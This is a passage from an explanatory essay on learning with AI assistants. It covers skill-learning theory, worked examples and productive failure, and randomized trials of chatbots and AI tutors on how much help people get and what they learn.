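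Where you get stuck can show what kind of problem you have. Someone who spends ten minutes hunting for the debugger's menu and then finds the fault quickly has mostly lost a habit. If they can operate the debugger but have no idea where to look for the fault, they are missing the skill itself. Someone who confidently repeats the same wrong answer may have learned an error from the AI, which *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls *mis-skilling*. They need correction before they practice more, because practice will strengthen the mistake.

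*How quickly does your score recover?* She can try another set of matched tasks a few days later, still without the assistant. If she returns to near her old score and speed, the first result was probably a temporary effect of switching the tools off, or a bad day. If she recognizes the methods but needs several weeks of practice to use them well again, deskilling is more likely. If practice alone doesn't help and the basic explanations are new to her, she has to learn the subject from the start.

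## Learning a new subject: theory first or practice first

Someone new to a subject can study explanations first and practice afterwards (top-down learning), or start by practicing and work out the explanations later (bottom-up learning). Beginners usually do better with explanations and solved examples first, and people who already know a fair amount do better with less help. One important exception is that trying a problem before the lesson can improve understanding even when the attempt fails.

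### How rules become habits and habits become rules

The cognitive scientist Ron Sun and his colleagues built CLARION, a computer model of skill learning that covers both directions, from rules to skill and from skill to rules. Most earlier models covered only the first. But *A Bottom-Up Model of Skill Learning* (Sun, Merrill and Peterson, 1998) points out that in several experiments people had learned to do a task well without first learning rules for it.

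CLARION has two levels. The top level holds explicit rules of the form "in this situation, do that". The bottom level is a small neural network that estimates how well each possible action would turn out in the current situation. Its knowledge is spread over many numbers that mean little individually, a bit like the knowledge of a driver who changes gear well but can't say how. CLARION usually chooses an action by combining the two levels' recommendations, then uses the outcome to update both.

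The bottom level learns slowly. If Q is its current estimate for an action and r is the reward that the action has just earned, the simplest version of the update is:

new Q = Q + α × (r − Q)

Here α is the learning rate. Suppose α is 0.1, Q starts at 0 and the action earns a reward of 1 every time. Q then reaches 0.65 after 10 attempts and 0.90 after 22. The real network adjusts many numbers at once, so its progress is less regular. The top level, by contrast, can gain a new rule after a single attempt.

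In top-down learning, someone gives the model a rule. The rule leads it to good actions, and each success raises the bottom level's estimate for that action, until the bottom level would choose it without the rule. *The Action-Centered Subsystem*, a set of lecture slides by Wilson, Helie and Sun, describes given rules as supervising this process. A rule saves the learner from searching for the right action, but the learner still has to practice it repeatedly.

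Bottom-up learning starts when the bottom level chooses an action that succeeds and no existing rule covers the case. The model then creates a rule for exactly that situation. For example, in a task where a mark keeps appearing in one of four positions, the model predicts the next position. If it correctly predicts 4 after the sequence 1 2 3 2 3, it stores the rule that 4 follows that sequence. If the rule keeps working, the model tries a broader version that ignores the first position in the sequence. If a rule fails, the model narrows or deletes it.

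To compare two versions of a rule, CLARION in effect gives each one this score:

(successes + 1) / (uses + 2)

A narrow rule that worked 7 times out of 8 scores 0.80, and a broad one that worked 9 times out of 20 scores about 0.45, so the model ranks the narrow one higher. The formula adds 1 to the successes and 2 to the attempts, so a rule that has succeeded in its only attempt scores about 0.67 instead of a perfect 1. A programmer does something similar if she fixes three missing-file errors, notices that she had started the program from the wrong folder each time, and checks the folder first when the error next appears.

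### Comparing the model with people

Sun and Zhang (2002), in *Top-Down versus Bottom-Up Learning in Skill Acquisition*, tried both directions of learning on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. One rule solves it: move all but the largest disc to the spare peg, move the largest disc, then move the rest on top of it. Moving "the rest" is the same puzzle with one disc fewer, so the shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 3 for two discs and 31 for five.

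Sun and Zhang compared how long people and the model took to make each move. The model could reproduce the human data with either direction of learning, but they judged top-down learning the better explanation. That is plausible for a puzzle that one short rule solves. Still, if both versions fit, the data are fairly weak evidence about which way people learned.

Experiments in which some people receive a rule and others don't are more informative. Slusarz and Sun (2001), in *The Interaction of Explicit and Implicit Learning*, applied CLARION to one that William Stanley and colleagues published in 1989. Participants ran a simulated sugar factory for 200 rounds. In each round they chose one of 12 workforce levels and tried to keep production at a target level. Production followed this formula:

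P = 2W − P₁ + N

W is the workforce, P₁ is the previous production level, and N is a random change of −1, 0 or 1. Participants didn't see the formula, but one group received a rule to choose the workforce level halfway between the previous production level and the target. For a target T, this makes W = (P₁ + T)/2, so the formula gives P = T + N. Since any result within one level of the target counted as a success, following the rule nearly solves the task.

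| Group | People: successes per 10 rounds | CLARION |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 1.97 | 2.28 |
| Explained their thinking after every 10 rounds | 2.57 | 2.95 |
| Saw 12 correct examples | 4.63 | 4.09 |
| Received the rule | 4.00 | 4.07 |

The rule doubled people's success rate to 40%. Anyone who followed it in every round would have succeeded at least two thirds of the time, even allowing for halfway points that fall between two levels, so people given the rule must often have done something else, perhaps because they forgot it or didn't trust it. Twelve examples helped about as much as the rule did.

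CLARION's scores are close to the human ones, but a close match was easier to achieve because Slusarz and Sun put the rule and the examples directly into the top level and changed a setting to imitate the people who explained their thinking. The match shows that a two-level system could produce these results, but not that people have one.

Slusarz and Sun also modeled a 1988 experiment by Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent, which tested whether it helps to look for the theory during practice. Participants tried to keep a simulated person "very friendly" by choosing how friendly to be in return. The person reacted to the participant's latest choice in an easy version, and to the choice before that in a harder one. After 20 rounds, the experimenters told some participants to search for the underlying rule. These participants did better than those who simply carried on in the easy version, but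 worse in the hard one. After another 20 rounds, the experimenters told them which choice mattered, and they then did better in both versions.

There were only 12 people in each group, and the task was artificial. But the result suggests that when a learner has practiced for a while and can't see what is causing their results, one sentence of explanation from an assistant may help more than another hour of guessing.

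### Solved examples and when to stop using them

John Sweller and Graham Cooper published the classic experiments on *worked examples*, which are problems shown with their solutions, in 1985. Some students learned algebra by solving one problem after another, while others alternated between studying a worked example and solving a similar problem. The second group got through the practice faster. Afterwards, they also solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors, but they had no clear advantage on problems with a different structure.

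The usual explanation is that working memory is limited. A beginner who has to isolate *a* in an equation must remember the goal, the current line and several possible moves, most of which won't help. That leaves little attention for noticing which kind of move suits which kind of equation. A worked example shows the right moves, so the student can study them instead of searching for them.

This advantage shrinks as people learn, and can become a disadvantage. Psychologists call this the *expertise reversal effect*. *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) reviews the experiments on it since the mid-1990s. Someone who already knows how to isolate *a* doesn't need relief from the search, so a line-by-line explanation gives them extra material to read and compare with what they know.

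A 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and three colleagues, described in Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, estimated the size of the reversal from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Learners with little prior knowledge did better with more support (d = 0.505), and learners with a lot of prior knowledge did better with less (d = −0.428). Both effects are medium-sized by the usual standards.

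"Support" in these studies includes help other than worked examples. The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities. There is no exact level of knowledge at which more help begins to do harm, and the same help can benefit a person in one part of a subject and hinder them in another. A programmer learning machine learning may need worked examples for the calculus but find them tedious for the code.

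A learner can check whether she still needs worked examples by attempting the next problem before she reads its solution. If she gets it right, she can skip the remaining examples of that kind. If she gets halfway, she can read only the step where she got stuck and finish the rest herself. An assistant makes it easy to keep reading explanations she no longer needs, because it will usually give a full one to anyone who asks.

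### Trying before the lesson

Research on *productive failure* seems to contradict the advice about worked examples. In this method, students attempt a problem they don't yet know how to solve, usually fail, and then have the lesson. *Productive Failure* (Kapur and Roll, 2023) describes a study by Kapur in which 133 ninth-grade students in Singapore spent four 50-minute lessons on standard deviation.

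In some classes, groups of students began with a table of the goals that three soccer players had scored in each of 20 years. The students had 40 minutes to invent a formula for how consistent a player was. Each group came up with six ideas on average, but no group found the standard deviation. The teacher then compared their ideas and taught them the standard deviation formula. In the other classes, the same teacher first explained the formula with worked examples, and the students then used it on the soccer problem.

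On a test the next day, the students who had tried first were better at explaining why the formula looks the way it does and at adapting it to new kinds of problems. Both groups calculated standard deviations about equally well.

A failed attempt at a problem could help a student understand the solution. Suppose a student tries to measure a player's consistency by adding up the differences between each year's goals and the player's average. The total is always zero because the years above the average cancel the years below it. When the teacher squares the differences, that student knows the squaring stops them from cancelling. A student who saw the formula first may remember only that it contains a square.

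The study is limited because Kapur compared whole classes instead of assigning students individually, and because a next-day test doesn't show what they remembered a month later. But Kapur and Roll also report much broader evidence from a meta-analysis by Sinha and Kapur of 166 comparisons with more than 12,000 participants. Problem-first students did better on conceptual understanding and on transfer to new problems (d = 0.36, 95% interval 0.20 to 0.51). If scores are bell-shaped, the average problem-first student would outscore about 64% of the others. The difference in carrying out procedures was close to zero (−0.03).

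The effect was as large as 0.58 when the lessons closely followed the principles of productive failure, but the overall result of 0.36 is safer to rely on. The studies that followed the principles most closely were mostly done in classrooms, where the groups could differ in more than the order of the lesson, and Kapur developed the method himself.

A course at ETH Zurich had a seemingly more striking result, but among students who chose to do extra work. Students could attempt problems before five key lectures each semester, and about 60% did. On average, 55% of students had passed the course in the past, and *Those who fail productively are all the wiser* (2021) reports that the success rate of those who did the problems was 20% higher. These students might well have passed more often even without the problems.

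Kapur and Roll don't recommend the method for every lesson. They suggest using it for three to five central ideas a semester, with problems on which students can make some progress and judge for themselves whether an approach works. The evidence comes mostly from science and mathematics. In the meta-analysis, children in second to fifth grade did slightly better when instruction came first, and so did students learning general skills such as how to design a fair experiment.

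### Choosing an order

The two lines of research conflict less than they appear to. Kapur's students struggled for 40 minutes, using ideas they already had, and then received a complete lesson, so they didn't have to discover statistics by themselves. Sweller and Cooper's result is mainly about students who had to learn a procedure and would otherwise have spent most of their practice searching for it.

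The order should depend on what the person wants to learn and what they already know. For a new procedure, such as solving equations or using a version-control program, it's better to start with a short explanation and a few worked examples. For a central idea that a person can reason about with everyday knowledge, such as how to measure consistency, it's worth spending half an hour trying to invent an answer before reading one. Someone who already knows most of a field can start with a real problem and look up what is missing. If a mistake could destroy data or hurt someone, theory should come first whatever the learner's level, unless there is a safe copy to practice on.

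In all of these cases, practice follows the explanation. Even the strongest evidence for teaching first comes from students who solved problems right after each example.

### Four people's advice

Most advice about learning with AI comes from people describing what worked for them. Gabriel Petersson, who left high school early and later became a researcher at OpenAI, uses project-first learning, with ChatGPT available to explain any part of the project at any time. He gets a working program, picks a part he doesn't understand, and asks ChatGPT about it. He then asks about whatever he doesn't understand in the answer, until the part makes sense.

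Leo Gao, an AI safety researcher, also prefers to start with the whole and look inside when something behaves strangely, though his argument isn't about AI. He likes that this approach always gives him a reason to learn the next thing, but he grants that building up from the smallest parts gives a much more complete understanding.

Justin Skycak, who works at the online mathematics school Math Academy, plans his learning from the goal down, then learns from the basics up. Someone who wants to understand how neural networks learn would list what that requires (the chain rule), what the chain rule requires (derivatives), and so on down to something they can already do. Then they would master each item on the way back up.

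Petersson's approach has a weakness that Skycak's avoids. If a learner lacks five layers of prerequisites, each of ChatGPT's answers will contain several new things he doesn't understand. Either he keeps asking about them until he reaches the basics, which he then learns in an awkward order, or he stops early with an explanation he can't use. But a learner who works through a long list of prerequisites first may lose interest before reaching anything he wanted to know, and some items on the list may be unnecessary.

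Neel Nanda's advice falls between the two. Nanda leads research at Google DeepMind on what happens inside AI models, and he has mentored many newcomers to that field. In 2025 he advised them to learn the bare minimum of basics as fast as possible, in a month at most, and then to learn by doing research. They would start with two to four weeks of small projects, each taking one to five days. He warns against spending months reading papers before writing any code. During the first month, he recommends mixing reading with coding, writing a simple language model from scratch, and learning the core techniques well enough to code them unaided.

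He also tells them to use language models regularly throughout. The models can fill in missing background, summarize papers and answer questions, and he recommends giving them the relevant paper or source code first. In one of his exercises, the learner describes a technique in their own words, asks the model what is wrong with the description, and revises it until it is right. Because models tend to flatter, he suggests pretending that somebody else wrote the description. He expected his advice about particular models to go out of date quickly.

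These are individual experiences, not controlled comparisons. Interviewers rarely hear from people who tried Petersson's method and gave up. Petersson had also worked as a software engineer before he learned machine learning this way, so the expertise reversal effect would predict that he needed less structure than a beginner. Nanda has seen many other people learn, but most were talented and had chosen a demanding field. His advice fits the experiments best because it gives beginners a short period of structure and then reduces it, but no experiment has tested whether one month is the right length.

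### Explanations are cheap now, but practice isn't

Before AI assistants, a project-first learner usually had to understand a program, at least roughly, before it would run, so getting it to work forced them to practice. Now the assistant can fix the program, and a learner can finish the whole project without solving any of its problems. Petersson's questions can restore some of that practice, but only if the learner chooses to ask them and then uses the answers.

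Suppose that learning a topic used to take one hour to find and read a good explanation and three hours of practice, so a person could learn five topics in 20 hours. If an assistant cuts the explanation to ten minutes, the person can learn about six topics in the same 20 hours with the same amount of practice per topic, or read explanations of 120 topics without practicing any of them.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why AI can seem to make learning many times faster when the gain in skill is more modest. The person with 120 explanations has learned something, and that may be enough for following a meeting, deciding what to study next, or similar purposes. But they are in roughly the same position as the people who received the sugar factory rule, and they haven't had 200 rounds to try out what they learned.

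An assistant can also make practice take somewhat less time. It can write exercises at the right level, mark them immediately, and help fix a badly installed program that might otherwise take up an evening. If that cut the three hours to two, the person could learn about nine topics. The learner still has to make the attempts, because those build procedural skill. Trials of AI tutors that leave the attempts to the student are therefore a better guide to the possible gains than how fast an assistant can explain something.

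### An example: learning backpropagation

Suppose a programmer wants to learn *backpropagation*, a method for training neural networks. She writes code well but has forgotten most of her calculus, so a short explanation should come first. She asks an assistant for a half-page explanation and one worked example, and spends ten minutes on them.

A neural network multiplies its input by adjustable numbers called weights to produce an output. Backpropagation works out how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. It starts at the output and works backwards, using the chain rule from calculus to multiply together the effect of each step on the next.

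She then closes the chat and tries a tiny network with two weights, w₁ and w₂, by hand:

h = w₁ × x

y = w₂ × h

E = (y − t)²

Here x is the input, y is the output, t is the correct answer and E is the error. She sets x = 2, w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = 3 and t = 1, which gives h = 1, y = 3 and E = 4.

E changes at a rate of 2(y − t) = 4 per unit of y, and y rises by h = 1 per unit of w₂. So the answer for w₂ is 4 × 1 = 4, which she gets right. For w₁, she multiplies 4 by x and gets 8.

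She can check her answer of 8 without an assistant. She raises w₁ from 0.5 to 0.501 and recalculates the error, which rises from 4 to about 4.024. That is a rate of roughly 24 per unit of w₁, so her answer is wrong, even though the explanation had seemed perfectly clear ten minutes earlier.

Now she has a specific question. She tells the assistant that she got 8 for w₁ but the check gives 24, shows her steps, and asks it to say which step to recheck without giving her the solution. The assistant tells her to look at how a change in h affects y. She sees that she left out w₂ and corrects the calculation to 4 × 3 × 2 = 24.

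Correcting an answer right after a hint doesn't show that she could produce it herself, so she closes the chat again and retries the problem with new numbers: x = 3, w₁ = 1, w₂ = 2 and t = 5. She gets 6 for w₂ and 12 for w₁, and both match the check. The whole session has taken about 45 minutes.

Five days later, she opens an empty file and rebuilds the network in code, including the check, with no assistant and no notes. Then she adds something she hasn't practiced, a second output that also depends on h. A change in w₁ now affects the total error by two paths. She has to add the two effects, and the check will show if she forgets one.

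If she can't remember where to begin, she rereads the short explanation, works through one example, and tries the rebuild again a few days later. If she only forgets how to write a loop over the weights, she can look it up in a manual, since that isn't what she set out to learn.

A colleague who uses calculus every week could instead spend the first 20 minutes trying to invent a way to work out how much each weight in the same two-weight network contributes to the error, using the nudging check to test his ideas. He might rediscover the chain rule method, or he might decide to nudge every weight in turn, which works for two weights but is far too slow for billions. Either way, he would know what problem backpropagation solves before he read how it works.

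## Getting help from AI without giving up the practice

When a programmer learning backpropagation got an answer wrong, she asked the assistant which step to recheck and then found the mistake herself. If she had asked for the corrected calculation, she would have finished sooner but practiced less. An assistant can give either kind of help, and the person asking usually decides which.

### Five kinds of help

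The checkout page charged some customers twice. Suppose this happened because impatient customers clicked "Pay" again, their browsers resent the order, and the shop treated it as a new one. A common fix is to give each order its own ID so the shop can recognize a repeat and ignore it. The table lists five kinds of help the programmer could ask for, starting with the one that leaves her the most work.

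| Kind of help | What she might ask | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a finished attempt | "Here is my fix. Is anything wrong with it?" | Finding her own errors |
| Hint | "Which part of the code should I look at?" | Deciding where to start |
| Explanation | "How can one purchase lead to two charges?" | Working out the cause |
| Partial solution | "Write the part that gives each order an ID. I'll do the rest." | Choosing a method and carrying out some of the steps |
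| Full answer | "Fix it." | Everything except reading and testing the fix |

The ranking is rough. A detailed explanation of her bug may give away the whole fix, while a full answer to a different problem is a worked example that leaves her own problem for her to solve. The ranking also depends on which skill she wants to keep. A hint about where to look is a small amount of help, but if she is trying to get better at finding faults, it removes the part she wanted to practice.

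*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes a simpler distinction that education researchers make. *Instrumental* help-seeking means asking for just enough help to carry on solving the problem yourself. *Executive* help-seeking means asking someone else to complete the problem or the next step, and it tends to go with poorer learning afterwards. The paper also cites a meta-analysis of 64 studies in which prompting learners to explain things themselves produced moderate gains. So instead of asking why the shop charged people twice, the programmer could write down her own explanation and ask whether it's right.

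People often ask AI for feedback at the wrong time. Riedl and Bogert's *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity* used data on 52,000 players from an online chess platform. Players were far more likely to seek AI feedback after doing well than after doing badly, but feedback on failures improved their later play, while feedback on successes made it worse. The players chose when to ask, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would give.

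Asking for as little help as possible isn't always best, either. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people. Those who practiced math with help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, while those who had no help improved by less than 2%. Researchers call the problem of deciding when to help the "assistance dilemma," a term that *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) applies to AI.

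### An open chatbot and a guarded tutor

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes the best-known trial of AI help. It took place in autumn 2023 at a Turkish high school, in about fifty classes with nearly 1,000 students. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a math topic, and the students practiced and then took a closed-book exam. Every exam problem closely resembled one they had just practiced.

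The school assigns students to ordinary classes at random, and the researchers assigned each class to one of three conditions for the practice period. Some classes had only their notes and textbook. Others also had an open chatbot, which ran on GPT-4 and worked much like ChatGPT. The rest had a guarded tutor that ran on the same model. Its prompt contained the correct solution, common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer.

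| | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28% | 32% |
| Open chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Guarded tutor | 65% | 32% |

(The two AI rows add the estimated effect to the no-AI average.) The open chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but those students scored 17% lower on the exam than students without AI, a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. The guarded tutor raised practice scores by 127% and had no detectable effect on exam scores. The estimate was −0.4 percentage points, with a margin of error that rules out a gain of more than about 2 points. So the guarded tutor prevented the drop in exam scores, but students don't seem to have learned more from it than from a textbook.

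Students with the open chatbot didn't notice that they had learned less, and those with the guarded tutor thought they had done better on the exam.

The loss has two obvious explanations. The chatbot may have misled students, since it got only 51% of the practice problems right when the researchers tested it with the students' most common message, "What is the answer?" Or students may have copied its answers and skipped the practice. They do seem to have copied, because their practice scores fell steeply on problems the chatbot tended to get wrong.

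Bastani and colleagues favor the second explanation, because the chatbot's reasoning errors on a practice problem made little difference to how students did on the matching exam problem. If copying caused the loss, current models wouldn't prevent it, even though they rarely get high school math wrong. But the evidence is fairly modest. For problems that the chatbot always got right, the estimated exam loss was 3.5 percentage points with a standard error of 2.7, so it could be due to chance. The guarded tutor also differed from the open chatbot both in having the correct solutions and in withholding them from students, and the trial can't separate the effects of the two.

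### Help on demand in chess

In a later experiment, Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani had chess-club members train on a computer platform for 12 weeks. According to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, the 216 participants all had at least a year of training.

*AI-Enabled Chess Training* describes what players saw on the platform. At critical moments, an alert appeared to show that the position contained a best move, without revealing it. After the player moved, the platform either confirmed that they had found the best move or showed them the one they had missed and explained why it mattered. Both groups in the experiment received these alerts, but one group also had a button that revealed the best move whenever the player wanted it.

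INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* reports that players without a button for AI help improved by 64%, while players with one improved by 30%. The gap remained when the researchers tested the players again weeks later, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*.

Players with the button also played 24% fewer training games, and many said that using it made training feel less rewarding. Playing fewer games probably explains part of the gap. If improvement were proportional to games played, that reduction would have cut the gain from 64% to about 49%, which still leaves a large difference.

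The harm came from asking for help in positions that were hard for the player but within reach. Requests in trivial or hopelessly difficult positions made little difference. The players chose when to ask, so this pattern is less certain than the main result. More motivated players were harmed less, but stronger players had no such protection.

Players knew the button was bad for them but used it more over time, from about five times a game in the first week to eleven in the last. When the researchers asked what kind of training they would choose in future, 40% of those who had the button chose no tips at all, the most popular answer.

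The experiment doesn't show that AI is bad for chess players, since both groups had AI help. Both also improved more than club members who hadn't joined the study, though people who sign up for 12 weeks of training may differ from those who don't.

In *Proximal State Nudging*, Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tried something similar to the alerts for driving. Their assistant shares control of a simulated car and guides learners toward situations they can handle with help but not yet alone. In two driving tasks with 60 people in total, it improved unaided driving up to seven times as much as ordinary shared control did, with half as many collisions as practicing alone. The sevenfold figure is the best case, and the sample was small.

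### Telling people how they use the assistant

The chess platform controlled the help that players received. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) instead let people have any help they wanted and tried to change what they asked for. In August 2026, 704 British adults practiced ten fraction problems and then took a six-problem test without AI. One group practiced without AI, and four groups had an assistant that explained how to approach a problem but gave the complete answer only if explicitly asked.

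Two of those four groups received feedback after each problem. The feedback described how they had just used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and what to pay attention to next. Two groups, one of which also received the feedback, could earn points with no cash value. A correct answer earned 10 points with no help or only guidance, 5 after the assistant gave an intermediate result, and 1 after it gave the complete answer.

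| Group | Problems on which they asked for the full answer | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for a full answer on a given problem (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of getting a test problem right by about half (odds ratio 1.51). The two groups with feedback averaged about 65% on the test and the two AI groups without it about 60%, a difference of a third of a problem. The points didn't significantly change either outcome, but they did make people use the assistant less overall.

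The feedback result is promising but fragile. Maier and colleagues used one-sided tests, and both effects would narrowly miss the standard threshold for significance with the more usual two-sided tests. The test of skill also came right after practice, so it doesn't show whether the effects last. The groups with feedback did about as well as people who had no AI, so feedback may have prevented a loss, but it didn't make practicing with the assistant better than practicing without it.

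It isn't clear that there was a loss to prevent. The AI-only group scored 3 points lower than the no-AI group, a difference well within chance, though the data are also consistent with a sizable loss or a modest gain. In an earlier fraction experiment, by contrast, people who had used AI did worse and gave up sooner. Maier and colleagues suggest that having to ask explicitly for the answer discouraged people from doing so, since only 39% of the AI-only group ever did.

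In the groups that had AI, people who asked for full answers more often did much worse on the test. This is probably partly because people who were bad at fractions asked for them more often.

### Workers who kept their gains

The Turkish trial and the fraction experiment found no sign that people learned more with AI than without it, and in the chess experiment, players with more AI help learned less. By contrast, customer support agents in *Generative AI at Work* resolved 15% more issues per hour, on average, with an AI assistant that suggested replies during live chats. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed 5,172 agents as their company introduced the assistant. New and less skilled agents improved the most, while the best agents worked slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly.

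The assistant sometimes went down for minutes or hours, which gave the researchers an unplanned test of how well agents worked without it. During these outages, agents who had been using the assistant still finished their chats roughly 15% to 25% faster than if they had never used it. The gain was small when the outage came one month after they started using it and larger when it came after three months, as one would expect if they were learning. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* takes this as a sign that the system didn't erode their skills.

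The agents who followed the suggestions most closely kept their speed during outages, while those who often ignored them showed no lasting gain. This suggests that taking a ready-made answer doesn't always prevent learning.

Outages were rare, though, so the estimates are noisy, and the chats during an outage may have been unusual. The researchers could measure how long those chats lasted but not whether the agent solved the customer's problem. Agents also chose how closely to follow the suggestions, so those who followed them closely may have been more eager to learn.

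### AI tutors in schools and universities

The measured benefit of AI tutors varied across trials in 2026. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports one of the better results, from 1,763 students in 48 classes in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers in half the classes used Gemini's Guided Learning, a tutoring mode, in half their math lessons. The teacher introduced the topic, pairs of students worked on it with Gemini, and the class then discussed it.

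Those classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others (95% interval 0.03 to 0.49), enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Students who were already good at math gained the most. Google tested its own product, but an outside organization wrote and ran the exams. The trial evaluated a whole way of teaching, so it can't show how much of the gain came from Gemini rather than from the pairs and the discussions.

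*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports on a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Students who were behind in math practiced on Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which gives hints and asks questions but doesn't give answers. They gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations more per year than students in the usual remedial lessons. That is about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without AI.

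Almost all the Tennessee students tried the tutor, but the median student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of the messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that Khanmigo was ready for a keen student who wanted a good tutor, but that most students don't use it that way.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found a larger gain. Instructors designed their own uses of AI, and their students scored 0.32 standard deviations higher (95% interval 0.06 to 0.59) on exams where they couldn't use AI, mostly supervised and on paper.

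AI can also help without answering any questions. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), AI chose each student's next practice problem, and those students did 0.15 standard deviations better on a certification exam. Human tutors don't seem to have a large advantage over AI tutors. *StudentBench* (2026) assigned people preparing for the GRE, a graduate school admission test, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and found that AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains.

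*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports the result that most directly challenges the advice to try first. In the study, 334 university students had 25 minutes to study an economics text before a test without AI. Some had only the text, some had an AI tutor throughout, and some had to read alone for 10 minutes before they could use the tutor. Fischer and colleagues expected the last group to do best.

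Instead, students who had the tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations above those with only the text, and those who had to wait scored 0.13 above, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference between the two tutor groups was borderline significant (p = 0.066), so the trial doesn't prove that waiting is harmful, but it makes it unlikely that waiting helped much. Students who had to wait sent a burst of long messages as soon as the tutor became available, while the others asked a little at first and more as they went on.

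### What might explain the split

The chess and economics results conflict most clearly, since free access to AI hurt in the chess trial and seemed to help in the economics trial. The difference may be in what people could get from the AI. Chess players could get the exact move they were supposed to find. The economics students hadn't seen the test questions, so they had no answers to copy, and an explanation of a confusing paragraph helped them read the next one. Neither trial tested this idea, but if it is right, free access is fairly safe when someone is trying to understand a text and riskier when they are practicing how to solve problems.

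Feedback may explain why the support agents learned from ready-made replies. In *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, Tsipursky (2026) suggests that a person gets useful feedback by revising a suggested reply, seeing how the customer reacts and then handling the next case, while a student who copies a solution skips the practice. The agents also saw suggestions modeled on the company's best conversations hour after hour, like a long series of worked examples. Tsipursky calls the feedback explanation a hypothesis, and nobody has tested it by randomly varying the feedback.

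Supervision probably matters as well. In Sierra Leone, where teachers planned the questions and led a discussion afterwards, only 5% of conversations were mainly attempts to get an answer. The Turkish classes also had a teacher in the room, but students used the chatbot on their own once practice began. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two trials differ in many other ways, including the AI model and the length of the course.

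The results also depend on what people would have done without AI. The economics students would have kept rereading the same few pages, while the Tennessee students would have worked in a small group with a teacher or used another math program. A tutor that looks impressive compared with rereading could look useless compared with the Tennessee alternatives.

Pooling studies hasn't settled why their results differ. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, tested whether task type, course length or model version explained the differences, and found no significant effect of any of them. Explanations that compare one trial with another are still mostly guesses. Comparisons within a single trial are more reliable. They show that a button revealing the answer made chess players learn less, and that a tutor that had the solutions but withheld them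 did less harm than an open chatbot.

### Study modes and how people get around them

Several companies now offer something like the guarded tutor. Maier and colleagues list ChatGPT's Study Mode, Gemini's Guided Learning and Claude's Learning Mode, which all emphasize guiding questions and support for the learner's own reasoning. These modes are a sensible default for a skill someone wants to keep.

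Their main weakness is that a learner working alone can leave the mode, or open another chat, whenever a question gets annoying. The trials used supervision to prevent this, which few people have at home. At the Turkish school, a teacher and another staff member attended every session to keep students off other websites. Fischer and colleagues ran their study in a supervised lab with restricted internet access, but two participants still kept the tutor or the text open during the test.

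Study modes can also put off the people who most need help. Maier and colleagues cite research in which withholding answers discouraged weaker learners and made them more dependent on the system. Other students barely use the tutor. LA School Report describes a program in which students averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, instead of the two 30-minute sessions they were supposed to do.

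### Three rules for asking

The first rule is to *attempt the problem before asking*. The attempt should produce a guess specific enough to be proved wrong. For the double charge, the programmer might write, "I think the page sends the order twice, because both charges have the same timestamp." She can then test that guess, and the assistant can correct it if it's wrong.

It's easy to satisfy this rule without thinking, by staring at the code until the time is up. The economics trial suggests that a fixed waiting period may not help, and no experiment has established how many minutes are best. It's better to ask when she has run out of ideas to test. A beginner with no ideas at all needs a worked example first. When she is reading to understand something, she can ask questions as they come up.

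The second rule is to *ask for the smallest help that gets you moving again*. She could paste in her attempt and write, "Tell me which part is wrong, but don't correct it." If that isn't enough, she can ask for an explanation of that part, and then for one step.

This fails when small requests add up to a full answer. In older tutoring programs, students who kept clicking for hints until the answer appeared tended to learn less. She can avoid that by making another attempt after each piece of help. Assistants also tend to give more help than people ask for. Maier and colleagues had to revise their assistant's instructions repeatedly, testing them on 55 sample messages, before it reliably stopped giving away answers. She may have to say "no code" explicitly and repeat it later in the conversation.

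Software can coach people to ask for more targeted help, but it's unclear how well that works. In *HelpCoach* (2026), people who had such a coach improved by 1.9 points on a knowledge test, compared with 1.2 points for people without one, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The third rule is to *close the answer and redo the work*. If she ends up with the full fix, she can restore the broken version, close the chat, and repair it again from memory. As with the backpropagation exercise, she should try again a few days later, preferably on a variation such as a page that sends two confirmation emails. People tend to skip this rule because the page already works. Putting the second repair in her calendar makes that less likely.

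She can also keep a simple version of Maier's feedback by writing down the most help she used on each task. Nobody has tested whether a homemade tally works as well as automatic feedback, but it would show her if she was using full answers more often, as the chess players did.

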